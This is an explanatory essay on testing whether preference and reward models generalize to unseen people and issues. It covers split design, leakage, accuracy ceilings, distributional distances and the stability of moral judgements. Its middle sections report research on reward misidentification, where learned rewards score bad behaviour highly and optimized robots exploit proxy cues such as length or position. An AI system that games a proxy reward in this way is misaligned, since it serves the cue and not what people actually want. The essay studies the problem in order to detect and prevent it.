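# Testing whether learned human preferences generalize to unseen people and unseen issues

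## How preference models are trained, and what it means to hold data out

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts what people will prefer. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train preference models on records of human judgements and use the predictions to steer how a chatbot answers. Researchers who study public opinion train a related kind of model to estimate how a population would answer a survey question it has not yet been asked. In both cases, the training data cover a limited number of people and questions, and most of the people and questions its later predictions concern are not in those data.

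Researchers usually test a preference model by holding data out, which means keeping some judgements entirely out of training and then comparing the model's predictions with them. How much a good score means depends on which judgements they held out, because a new answer from someone whose other answers are in the training data is much easier to predict than an unseen person's answer on an unseen issue.

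### Learning from choices

Most chatbot training relies on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a person chose. That person is called the annotator, and the question or topic the judgement is about is called the issue. A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any response a score, called its reward, which is meant to predict how much people would prefer it.

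Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, a) for the reward of response a to prompt x. The probability that a person picks a over b is then

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding ten to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it, and a reward of 3 on one prompt does not mean the same as a reward of 3 on another.

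To fit the model, a training program computes a loss for each pair of responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives this loss as the logarithm of 1 + exp(reward of the rejected response − reward of the chosen one). If the chosen response's reward is higher by 2, the loss is 0.13; if it is lower by 2, the loss is 2.13. The program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss, which amounts to finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Each pair pushes on the rewards in proportion to the probability that the model assigned to the rejected response (0.12 and 0.88 in these examples), so a pair that the model gets wrong has more influence than one it gets right. The loss doesn't take into account why the annotator chose a response, so the model can reduce it by using any feature of the text that separates chosen from rejected responses.

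Developers mostly use the finished reward model for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. They also use it to filter training data and for best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot generates N answers and they keep the one with the highest score.

The formula has no term for the person who chose. According to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), standard practice assumes everyone shares the same preferences and merges the annotators' judgements before training, for instance by majority vote. This produces a pooled model, which makes the same prediction for every person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that this is like inventing one user whose preferences are the population's average. If 51% of people prefer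 the first of two responses and 49% the second, a chatbot that always gives the first leaves the same 49% dissatisfied every time, and one that gives each response in proportion to its support leaves everybody dissatisfied about half the time. They propose an adaptive model, which changes its prediction according to who the person is or what that person chose before.

### Predicting how a group answers

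The second family of models is trained on survey data. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) give a language model a multiple-choice question and a short description of a group, such as people who live in the southern United States. The probability the model assigns to each option's letter as the next piece of text is its prediction of the share of the group that chooses that option.

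The target is the real division. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, give the example of Andorrans' interest in politics: 15.16% very interested, 29.02% somewhat, 28.31% not very and 27.51% not at all. A model that put all its probability on the commonest answer would be wrong about 71% of Andorrans. Both teams therefore train on the whole distribution, with a loss known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

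$$\sum_i p_{\text{human}}(i)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{human}}(i)}{p_{\text{model}}(i)}$$

The sum runs over the answer options. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose. Models in this family are adaptive because their predictions can change with the group named in the prompt, but they predict the share of a group that will choose each answer, not how any one member will answer.

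### The data that recur

Two collections of preference pairs and two surveys supply much of the evidence on whether any of this generalizes.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. Participants wrote their own prompts, many of them about values or controversies, and filled in a survey about themselves. All spoke English, and the sample leans White, Western and educated. Researchers keep using PRISM largely because, as *PRISM-X* (2026) notes, few datasets have what is needed to study personal preferences.

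Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduced a larger dataset, Community Alignment, in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The researchers prompted a language model to write responses that reflect differing values, because they couldn't learn which outlook a person prefers from a choice between two responses with the same outlook.

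OpinionQA consists of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls, with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues assembled it in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) to compare language models with those groups. Suh and colleagues use about 500 of the questions.

The World Values Survey asks people about family, religion, morality, politics and other topics. Its 2017–2022 wave covers 66 countries and more than 80,000 respondents.

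### The grid of people and issues

All four collections can be laid out as a table with a row for each person, group or country, a column for each issue, and each judgement in its own cell. A split is the rule that assigns cells to training or testing, and the grid below shows the kinds of test it can produce. The training data includes judgements from Ana, Bilal and Chen, but none from Dora and none from anyone about assisted dying.

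| | Taxes | Immigration | Religion in schools | Assisted dying (new issue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | train | train | test: both known | test: new issue |
| **Bilal** | train | test: both known | train | test: new issue |
| **Chen** | test: both known | train | train | test: new issue |
| **Dora (new person)** | test: new person | test: new person | test: new person | test: both new |

When the person and the issue both appear in the training data, the model fills in a missing judgment. To predict Ana's view on religion in schools, it can use her views on taxes and immigration and what Bilal and Chen think about religion in schools. For Ana on assisted dying, it still has her other views but no examples of how anyone judges the subject, so it must generalize from the other issues. For Dora on taxes, it has other people's views on taxes but none of Dora's views on any issue. For Dora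 on assisted dying, in the bottom right corner, it has no views from Dora and no examples of how anyone judges the subject.

Other fields faced the same problem earlier. *Toward more realistic drug–target interaction predictions* (2014) sets out these four cases for models that predict whether a drug acts on a protein, and notes that the most widely used design tested models on drugs and proteins that both appeared in the training data. Barreto and colleagues draw part of the distinction for preferences, separating generalization within users, to new judgements by people in the training data, from generalization between users, to anyone in the population.

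In practice, a random split of judgements produces only the "both known" kind of test, where the person and the issue both appear in the training data. The median annotator in PRISM made 19 comparisons. If a random fifth of all comparisons go to the test set, the chance that all 19 of that person's comparisons go there is 0.2 to the 19th power, or about one in 19 trillion. Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics, with about 250 conversations per topic, and a random split won't remove a topic of that size from training either. To test a model on new people or new issues, researchers have to deliberately hold out all the judgements by some people or on some issues.

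Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model through training data that should have been separate. The most common source is having the same person's judgements in both the training and test sets. A model with access to annotators' identities can then use what it has learned about a person's preferences to predict their test judgements. Even a pooled model, which does not use identities, may benefit, because people who write their own prompts return to the same subjects in the same style, and the model can learn which responses are preferred after prompts like those. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, therefore move all of a user's pairs into or out of the training data together, to avoid what they call "user preference leakage".

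Leakage can also occur inside a single question. A PRISM participant rates up to four responses to the opening prompt, which yields up to six pairs. If the training data show that the participant rated response A above B and B above C, it follows that A ranks above C, and a test on that pair measures little more than memorization. Data preparation can also cause leakage. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. The model scores responses on criteria that a language model proposes after reading annotators' choices. For each round of testing, the researchers generated new criteria from the training participants' choices alone. If they had generated the criteria once from everyone's choices, the test participants would have influenced the model before the test.

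The fullness of the grid limits which cells researchers can test. In PRISM each prompt has one annotator, so holding out a person also holds out that person's prompts. Researchers can test a held-out person on a known issue only if they first group prompts into topics. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, which allows a cleaner test in which researchers remove one annotator and keep at least nine other answers to the same prompt. Everyone in a poll gets the same questions, so survey grids are nearly complete. Cao and colleagues used this to build a real version of the table above. They trained on 46 countries and 150 questions from the World Values Survey, then tested on new questions for those countries, the old questions for new countries, and new questions for new countries.

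Published work may call users "unseen" even when the model gets some examples from them before the test. In *LoRe* (2025), a method for personalizing reward models, one experiment has 1,000 simulated "seen" users with 45 training examples each and 1,000 "unseen" users with nine each. The shared part of the model is trained without the unseen users, but the model gets their nine examples before predicting their preferences. The 1,000 test prompts are also new, but they don't necessarily cover new issues. A new prompt about taxes still falls under the issue of taxes, so whether a test covers a new issue depends on how broadly the researchers defined the issues.

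### What to compare a score with

Accuracy on preference pairs is usually measured as pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing scores 50% on pairs and less on tests with more options. In most categories of *RewardBench 2*, only one of the four responses to each prompt is correct, so random guessing scores 25%.

Many preferences are nearly universal, so a model can beat chance by learning only those. The pooled model is a fairer comparison for testing whether a model has learned how people differ. Barreto and colleagues describe the choice between two responses as a game. A player who must choose before learning who the user is can do no better than pick the majority's favourite, which is right 51% of the time when users split 51 to 49. A player who learns the user's identity first can pick that user's own favourite. This second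 strategy is never worse on average, and its advantage over the first is the potential gain from adapting to each user. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) adds a stricter comparison by scoring one user's held-out pairs with another user's personal model, which should do worse than the user's own if training has personalized the models.

The ceiling, the best score any model could reach, is below 100% because people do not always repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same response pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The figure was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better.

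When people repeat their own earlier choices 68% of the time, the ceiling on a predictor's accuracy lies between 68% and 80%. Suppose a person facing a given pair picks a favourite with probability p on each occasion, independently. Two sessions then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², whereas a predictor that always names the favourite is right with probability p. If p is the same for every pair, 68% agreement implies p = 0.8 and a ceiling of 80%. If some pairs have a fixed answer and the rest are coin tosses, the ceiling is 68%. Other mixtures give ceilings in between. The same reasoning puts the ceiling for the "much better" pairs between 74% and 85%. The researchers tested their own model on those pairs, and it reached 72.8% on participants absent from its training data. That is rather good if the ceiling is near 74%, but the range is rough because few judgements were repeated.

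*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that a language model given the written criteria behind each user's preferences chose correctly in 98% to 99% of cases, while the best existing reward model reached 75.94%. This kind of ceiling shows that the criteria determine the answers, but it is not evidence that a person would make the same choice again a week later.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) further complicate the idea of a ceiling in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that annotators often answer without holding a settled preference, and they find that this inconsistency is systematic, since removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Random inconsistency lowers the ceiling, but a model can learn to predict inconsistency that follows the wording of a question or the order of the responses. Its accuracy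 then rises even though it has learned nothing the annotators care about.

### Measuring distance between distributions

The survey models predict distributions of answers, so accuracy does not suit them. Measures that ignore the order of the answers do not suit them either. Santurkar and colleagues imagine a question that everyone answers with "a great deal". One model predicts that everyone will answer "a fair amount", and another predicts "not at all". A measure that ignores order would score the two models as equally wrong, even though the first is closer.

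The Wasserstein distance captures the difference. It is the least total movement of probability along the answer scale that turns one distribution into the other, where moving all of the probability by one step counts as 1. On a four-point scale, the first model in that example is at distance 1 and the second is at distance 3. A less extreme case is the comparison between the Andorran answers about politics and an even guess of 25% for each option.

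| Per cent | Very interested | Somewhat | Not very | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andorrans | 15.16 | 29.02 | 28.31 | 27.51 |
| Even guess | 25.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| Surplus to move one step right | 9.84 | 5.82 | 2.51 | 0 |

The even guess puts 9.84 points too many on "very interested". Moving them one step right leaves "somewhat" with 34.84 points, 5.82 more than it needs. Moving those 5.82 points to the next answer leaves it with 2.51 too many, which move to "not at all". In total, 18.17 points move one step, which gives a distance of about 0.18. Santurkar and colleagues divide this by the largest possible distance, here 3, so that the distance for every question falls between 0 and 1. The result is 0.06.

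So an even guess, made with no knowledge of Andorra, can come within 0.06 of the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. Distances therefore need reference points. Suh and colleagues use the even guess as the equivalent of chance, which averages 0.178 across their OpinionQA questions. For the equivalent of a ceiling, they redraw samples from the real respondents and measure how far these fall from the original answers, which gives 0.031. A model at 0.10 would be a little over halfway from chance to the ceiling. The resampling distance also varies with the size of the group, from 0.013 for people aged 65 and over to 0.043 for those who did not finish high school, so part of a small group's larger error may come from the survey itself. For a pooled comparison, Cao and colleagues replace the country in the prompt with another at random. Any accuracy that remains after the swap does not depend on knowledge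 of the particular country.

A small distance measured across the whole population can hide large errors in the predictions for groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani's October 2026 survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size. Members of the first group prefer option A with probability 0.8 and members of the second with probability 0.2, but the model predicts the reverse. The true and predicted shares for A in the whole population are both 0.5, the average of 0.8 and 0.2, so the distance is zero even though the prediction for each group is off by 0.6.

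Testing the model on individual choices would reveal the reversal. If the model always predicted the option it rated more likely for a person's group, it would be right 20% of the time. A pooled model could do no better than 50% on this question, and a model without the reversal would reach 80%.

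## When a model has learned a value and when it has learned something that goes with it

A good score on held-out judgements is evidence that a preference model predicts people's choices. Developers usually want to conclude that the model has also learned what people care about. Three claims tend to be confused with one another. The first is that the model predicts people's choices. The second is that it predicts them for the reasons people have, so that if people choose a response because it is honest, its honesty also raises its score. The third is that the model would still predict their choices if the features that usually accompany those reasons changed, for example if honest answers became shorter than dishonest ones.

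An underlying value is something a person cares about that explains their choices across different questions, even when surface cues change. A surface cue is a feature, such as length or style, that correlates with people's choices in the data but isn't the reason for them. The same feature can be a cue for one person and a value for another. Most people who pick long answers probably want the information in them, but someone reading on a phone may care about length itself and want short answers.

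A model can predict people's choices accurately from a cue that accompanies their reasons, without using the reasons themselves. It can also keep predicting well after one cue changes if it relies on another that stayed the same, so robustness to a single change doesn't establish that it uses people's reasons. A model that does use those reasons can still have a mediocre score if people are inconsistent.

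How much this difference matters depends on how the model is used. Accurate prediction is enough for a company that only wants to forecast which of two answers its current users will pick. It isn't enough for training a chatbot on the model's rewards, because training pushes the chatbot's responses towards whatever earns a high reward, including combinations of features that were rare in the responses people originally compared.

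### From accuracy to values

The inference from a good score to a learned value needs four premises:

1. The model accurately predicts judgements that it did not see in training.
2. A reward based on anything other than the value would not predict those judgements as accurately.
3. People's judgements of the responses they happened to see are a guide to how they would judge the responses they did not see.
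4. The judgements come from a value that people hold, and not from chance or from the way someone put the question.

A split without leakage can establish the first premise. The other three need separate evidence, which a higher score does not provide.

Suppose people always choose the more honest of two answers, and in 90% of the training pairs the more honest answer is also the longer one. A reward that measures honesty would predict every choice, but one that only counts words would fail whenever the more honest answer is shorter.

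| Test pairs | Honesty reward | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| New people, same kind of pairs | 100% | 90% |
| Topics where length and honesty are unrelated | 100% | 50% |
| Topics where the more honest answer is shorter in 90% of pairs | 100% | 10% |

The length reward is right whenever the longer answer is the more honest one, so its accuracy equals the share of such pairs. Testing on new people doesn't change that share, so the length reward would still score 90% on a thousand new annotators, or on a country absent from training, as long as the pairs were of the same kind. To show that the reward tracks length rather than honesty, a researcher has to test it on pairs where the two are related differently.

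A test split can distinguish a learned value from something that goes with it only on pairs where the two predict different choices. If they predict the same choice on 900 of 1,000 ordinary test pairs, only the other 100 provide evidence about which one the model has learned. An average over the whole test set obscures the results on those 100 pairs.

Training favours honesty here, but only slightly. A reward that depends only on length reaches its lowest loss, 0.33, when it scores the longer answer about 2.2 higher, while an honesty reward can bring the loss close to zero. But length is far easier to detect than honesty. A large model could also rely on length in most cases and memorize the exceptions. It would then score 100% on the training pairs and 90% on new ones. The 90% would look suspicious only to a researcher who knew that 100% was possible, and nobody knows that with real annotators.

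### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They wrote the true reward for each task and used it to generate preferences between recorded movements. They then trained reward models on 52,326 of these preferences and used reinforcement learning to find the behaviour that each learned reward scored highest. For comparison, they trained other robots directly on the true reward.

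| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success of robot trained on learned reward | Success of robot trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The fault lay in the learned rewards, not the reinforcement learning, since each reward scored the bad behaviour higher than the good behaviour (277 to 124 in the feeding task).

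In the feeding robot example, the spoon approached the mouth from in front of the face in nearly all the recorded movements. While the spoon is in front of the mouth, a reward can rank movements correctly using either the distance between the two or the signed difference in their positions, because both shrink as the spoon gets closer. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the distance grows again, but the signed difference becomes negative and keeps falling. A robot trained to minimize the signed difference therefore carries the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

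Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward has low error on held-out preferences, but optimizing it produces behaviour that does poorly on the true reward. Their set-up rules out several other explanations, because the preferences came from a definite reward and the model had plenty of data and all the information it needed to recover that reward. Test accuracy was also a poor guide to which rewards were safe to use. Some models failed with accuracy above 99%, and in some comparisons the model with higher held-out accuracy led to worse behaviour.

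Robot arms described by a handful of numbers are very different from chatbots, so the failure rates in the table don't measure how often language reward models go wrong. But the same mechanism applies to both. Optimization searches for high scores, so it tends to find cases where a cue doesn't match the value, even if they were rare in the data. A chatbot trained on the length reward would write longer and longer answers, and soon few of them would resemble those for which length had been a good sign of honesty.

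Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built tasks that come close to the toy case. In one, an agent in a small grid world has to pick up a key. In training, there is a 90% probability that the key is yellow and the other object is not, while at test time either can be any colour. They ran each training method five times from different random starting points. The same method could learn to reward either the goal or a misleading cue such as colour, and its average result depended mostly on how many of the five runs rewarded the cue.

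They also tried a remedy that selects the comparisons whose answers should most reduce the model's uncertainty about the reward and sorts the results into a full ranking. This raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7 on a task where the agent must cross a strip of lava. On the key task, the average return rose only from 10.6 to 11.5, and with five runs per method, the statistical evidence for an improvement is weak.

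### When people's aims shape their questions

The toy case assumes that everyone judges the same kind of pairs. In most chatbot data, people write their own prompts, and what they want affects both what they ask and how they judge the replies. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) analyses this as a problem of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen under conditions nobody observed.

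In a drug trial, each patient would have one outcome with the drug and another without it, but researchers see only one. In preference data, the prompt and its two responses take the place of the drug. Each person would make some choice for every possible prompt and pair of responses, but the data contain only their choices for the few they saw. Predicting a preference for new text means estimating one of the missing choices.

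The recorded choices are a sound basis for that estimate if three conditions hold. First, each recorded choice must be the one the person would really make on seeing those responses. Second, which texts a person sees must be unrelated to how that person would judge them (unconfoundedness). Third, every combination of prompt and responses must have some chance of appearing in the data (positivity).

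No language dataset can meet the last condition, because almost every text is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that texts affect choices only through a limited number of features, such as topic, accuracy and length. They call these features latent because nobody records them directly. It is then enough for the dataset to contain every combination of features, because a model can predict the choice between two new responses from choices between old responses with the same features.

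If people's aims affect what they ask, the combinations have to occur for each aim separately. Write z for the features of a prompt and its two responses together, and c for the person's aim. The requirement, called latent overlap, is

$$0 < P(z \mid c) < 1 \quad \text{for every } z \text{ and every } c.$$

When two features nearly always occur together, overlap technically holds but the data contain few useful cases. For normally distributed features with correlation ρ, the share of pairs in which one feature favours the first response and the other favours the second is

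$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

This is 50% when the features are unrelated and 14% at a correlation of 0.9. The 10% in the toy case corresponds to a correlation of 0.95.

To measure the effect, the experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses have scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. Choices between responses were generated from a reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. Each reward model was trained on 15,000 pairs without access to the scores. One test set had the same correlation between the two features as the training data, and another contained only pairs in which the two features favoured different responses.

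| Correlation in training | Pairs where the features disagree, by the formula | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, features opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Even the model trained on unrelated features loses almost five points on opposed pairs, so the correlation does not explain the whole gap between the last two columns. Comparing the rows within each column isolates its effect. As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, accuracy falls by only 1.7 points on the usual test but by 6.7 on opposed pairs, which is nearly half of the model's lead over chance. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the lower rows are not unusual.

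Confounding makes overlap harder to achieve. In one example, medical experts ask about specialized topics and like the jargon-filled answers they receive, while other users ask simpler questions and rarely see such answers. A model trained on both groups' judgments can learn that jargon is good, although the data contain almost nothing about how the other users would react to it. If researchers assigned prompts at random, both groups would judge the same answers, and any disagreement between them would appear in the data.

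The main case study uses HH-RLHF, a collection of preference pairs that Anthropic released in 2022. In one part, annotators asked for assistance and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response, and the dataset records the less harmful one as preferred. Each type of prompt therefore always comes with the same annotator aim. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell later added synthetic judgements that rate each part by the other part's standard, so researchers can ask how someone concerned with helpfulness would judge responses to a prompt meant to provoke harm.

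Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which aim and prompt type matched in 50% (no confounding) to 100% of cases (as in the original data). They trained three kinds of reward model, each given the annotator's aim. The basic model takes the aim as an extra input next to the text. The two-headed model first builds one summary of the text without using the aim, then computes a separate reward for each aim. The adversarial model adds a second network that is trained to predict the aim from that summary, and training penalizes summaries that make the prediction accurate. Because aim and prompt type go together, this discourages the model from using the prompt type as a cue.

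| Matching share in training | Basic: matched test | Basic: mismatched test | Two-headed: matched | Two-headed: mismatched | Adversarial: matched | Adversarial: mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.0% | 62.9% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 58.4% | 67.2% | 60.6% | 67.6% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 67.9% | 56.3% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 67.9% | 53.8% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

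Every pair in the original data is matched, so an ordinary held-out test corresponds to the matched columns. As confounding increases, the adversarial model improves from 66.3% to 68.4% on matched pairs but drops from 63.7% to 53.5% on mismatched pairs, not far above chance. A developer who relied on the ordinary test would pick the training data that generalize worst.

The better designs help only when the training data include some mismatched pairs, because no design can recover information that the data don't contain. When 10% of the training pairs are mismatched, the adversarial model scores three points higher than the basic one on mismatched tests. When none are, it scores slightly lower.

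The mismatched labels are synthetic, so these scores measure agreement with a simulation of what annotators would have chosen. The models are also small networks on top of a fixed language model, and a larger model trained in full might do better. On the other hand, the task was easier than usual because every model was given the annotator's aim, which ordinary data rarely include. PRISM's participants judged replies to their own prompts, so its data have the link between prompts and aims that causes the problem. Holding out some participants does not remove this link, because the test participants' prompts also reflect their own aims.

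### Comparisons designed to separate explanations

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that the problem should be addressed mainly by changing how researchers collect data. Their ideal is a randomized experiment, in which a representative group of people judge prompts and responses assigned to them at random. Because the assignment is random, what people see does not depend on what they want.

Random assignment does not separate features that occur together in the responses themselves. For example, complete answers tend to be long no matter who reads them. One proposed solution is to generate two responses to the same prompt that differ in a single feature, and to balance such pairs across groups of users. Averaging over many pairs shows how much that feature alone changes the chance that people choose a response. In the toy case, a researcher would commission pairs in which the more honest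 answer is shorter until they made up half of the data. The length reward would then score 50% in both training and testing.

They also suggest focusing on the pairs the model is least certain about and asking people for a short reason for each choice. These reasons could show which features matter without anyone having to list them all in advance.

Each of these methods has a practical difficulty. A language model asked to shorten an answer may also remove a caveat, which changes how honest the answer is. Researchers can only vary features they have thought of, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that an incomplete list biases the estimates. The reasons people give for their choices may be as unreliable as the choices themselves. Still, a few hundred pairs of this kind would show more clearly whether a reward follows honesty or length than many thousands of ordinary ones.

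### Whether there is a stable value to learn

The argument so far assumes that some value lies behind people's choices. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) explain in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* why unstable answers count against this assumption. If values anchor people's judgements across different situations, people should at least judge the same situation the same way twice.

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, and asked them again six to eight days later. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from saying the sacrifice should be made to saying it should not, or the reverse. When 241 of the participants answered a third time, the odds of a new change were about three times as high for those who had already changed once. Changes made for good reasons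 ought to last, so although some participants might have had such reasons, this pattern suggests that others did not.

Choices between two options show similar instability. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated the same six comparisons, with the patients and their characteristics in a different order. In the larger of their two studies, which had usable data from 52 participants, people gave their own more common answer 99% of the time on cases where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on cases where people disagreed with one another. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer. Carelessness is an unlikely cause, because people took longer when they departed from their usual answer.

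A follow-up study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), analysed responses from 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their response to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs.

Boerstler and colleagues define stability as the share of occasions on which a person gives their more common answer. This share also estimates the ceiling, and it is about 99% for the uncontroversial cases and 87% for the controversial ones. The estimate is slightly too high, because even in 20 tosses of a fair coin, the more common side comes up 59% of the time on average.

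To measure the effect on actual models, Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group of people than for the most stable group. In three of four analyses, error for the least stable group also grew as more choices separated the test data from the training data, which suggests that the way these people decided did change somewhat.

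The ceiling is therefore lowest where values conflict, and we learn the most about a person's priorities from those cases. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* left them out by testing its model only on the "much better" pairs. This makes the score easier to interpret but limits it to clear preferences.

Cues are also harder to detect when people choose inconsistently. In the toy case, let q be the probability that people choose the more honest answer when it is the shorter one. On those pairs, the honesty reward is right with probability q and the length reward with probability 1 − q. Those pairs make up 10% of the test, so the honesty reward leads overall by 0.1 × (2q − 1). The lead is 10 points if people are perfectly consistent, 7.4 points at q = 0.87, and 4 points at q = 0.7, which could easily go undetected in a small test set.

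The usual reply to the objection is that values can be steadier than single choices. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for this, since someone whose rewards never change will still waver between options with similar rewards. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each characteristic of the patients. In the controversial cases, people changed their answers most when their own weights put the two patients close together (the correlation between stability and the size of the gap was 0.43).

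Some values seem steadier than single choices, but asking a general question doesn't guarantee a steadier answer. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people how far they agree with general statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collect the correlations between people's scores on two occasions from two earlier studies. Purity was the steadiest in both, at 0.82 and 0.75, while fairness reached 0.68 in one and 0.46 in the other. For the dilemmas in their own study, the correlation was 0.66, which is in the same range. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, likewise found that judgements of dilemmas and of general moral statements were about equally stable on three measures.

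Another way to look for stable values is to combine many choices. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session of each participant and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. Models of a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule without error agreed on 88.6%. They take the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. But a person with constant values who decides close calls inconsistently would also fall below 88.6%, which weakens that evidence.

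Ghafouri and colleagues list signs that an answer reflects a genuine preference. The person gives the same answer later and under an equivalent wording, the answer predicts what the person does, and it fits with related attitudes. Most preference datasets record each judgement once, in one wording, so researchers cannot check even the first two signs. Even if annotators answered repeatedly and consistently, one could take "helpful" to mean informative while another took it to mean emotionally supportive. A model trained on their pooled answers would combine answers to two different questions.

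## Testing on people the model has never seen

Researchers test preference models on held-out people in two ways. In a test without examples, the model gets a prompt and two responses and has to predict the choice of somebody about whom it has no information. In a test with examples, the model first gets a few of the new person's choices, adapts to them, and then predicts that person's other choices. A score of 65% means something different in each. Without examples, it mostly reflects how alike people's preferences are. With examples, it also depends on how fast the model can find out where one person differs from the rest. (Some researchers supply a demographic description of the person instead, which has problems of its own.)

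### How many people a test needs

A model's average loss on a sample of people will differ somewhat from its average loss on the whole population. Barreto and colleagues worked out how large the difference can be when the sample consists of several judgements from each of several people. They scale the loss on each judgement to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is no larger than

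$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[\,g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

- m is the number of annotators and n is the number of judgements from each.
- δ is the chance that the bound fails. For 95% confidence it is 0.05, which makes g about 3.69.
- W is the variance of the loss within a person. It is large if the model predicts some of a person's judgements well and others badly.
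- B is the variance between people in their average loss. It is large if the model predicts some people well and others badly.

Collecting more judgements per person shrinks W/n but doesn't change B. A thousand more answers from Ana would show very precisely how well the model predicts Ana, but not how well it predicts Dora.

For example, a test might have a budget of 10,000 judgements, with W = 0.05 and B = 0.01, so that people's average losses have a standard deviation of 0.1.

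| People | Judgements from each | Bound on the difference | Ordinary 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.062 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

With 10,000 judgements from 100 people, the bound is 0.043. Unlimited judgements from each of those people would lower it only to 0.042, while spreading the 10,000 judgements over 1,000 people would lower it to 0.012.

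The bound is pessimistic, especially for small samples. With ten people it would be 0.25 even if W and B were both zero, because the terms in g allow for rare kinds of people whom a sample of ten would probably miss. The last column shows the usual margin of 1.96 standard errors, which assumes that sample averages follow a normal distribution. That assumption is reasonable for a thousand people but doubtful for ten.

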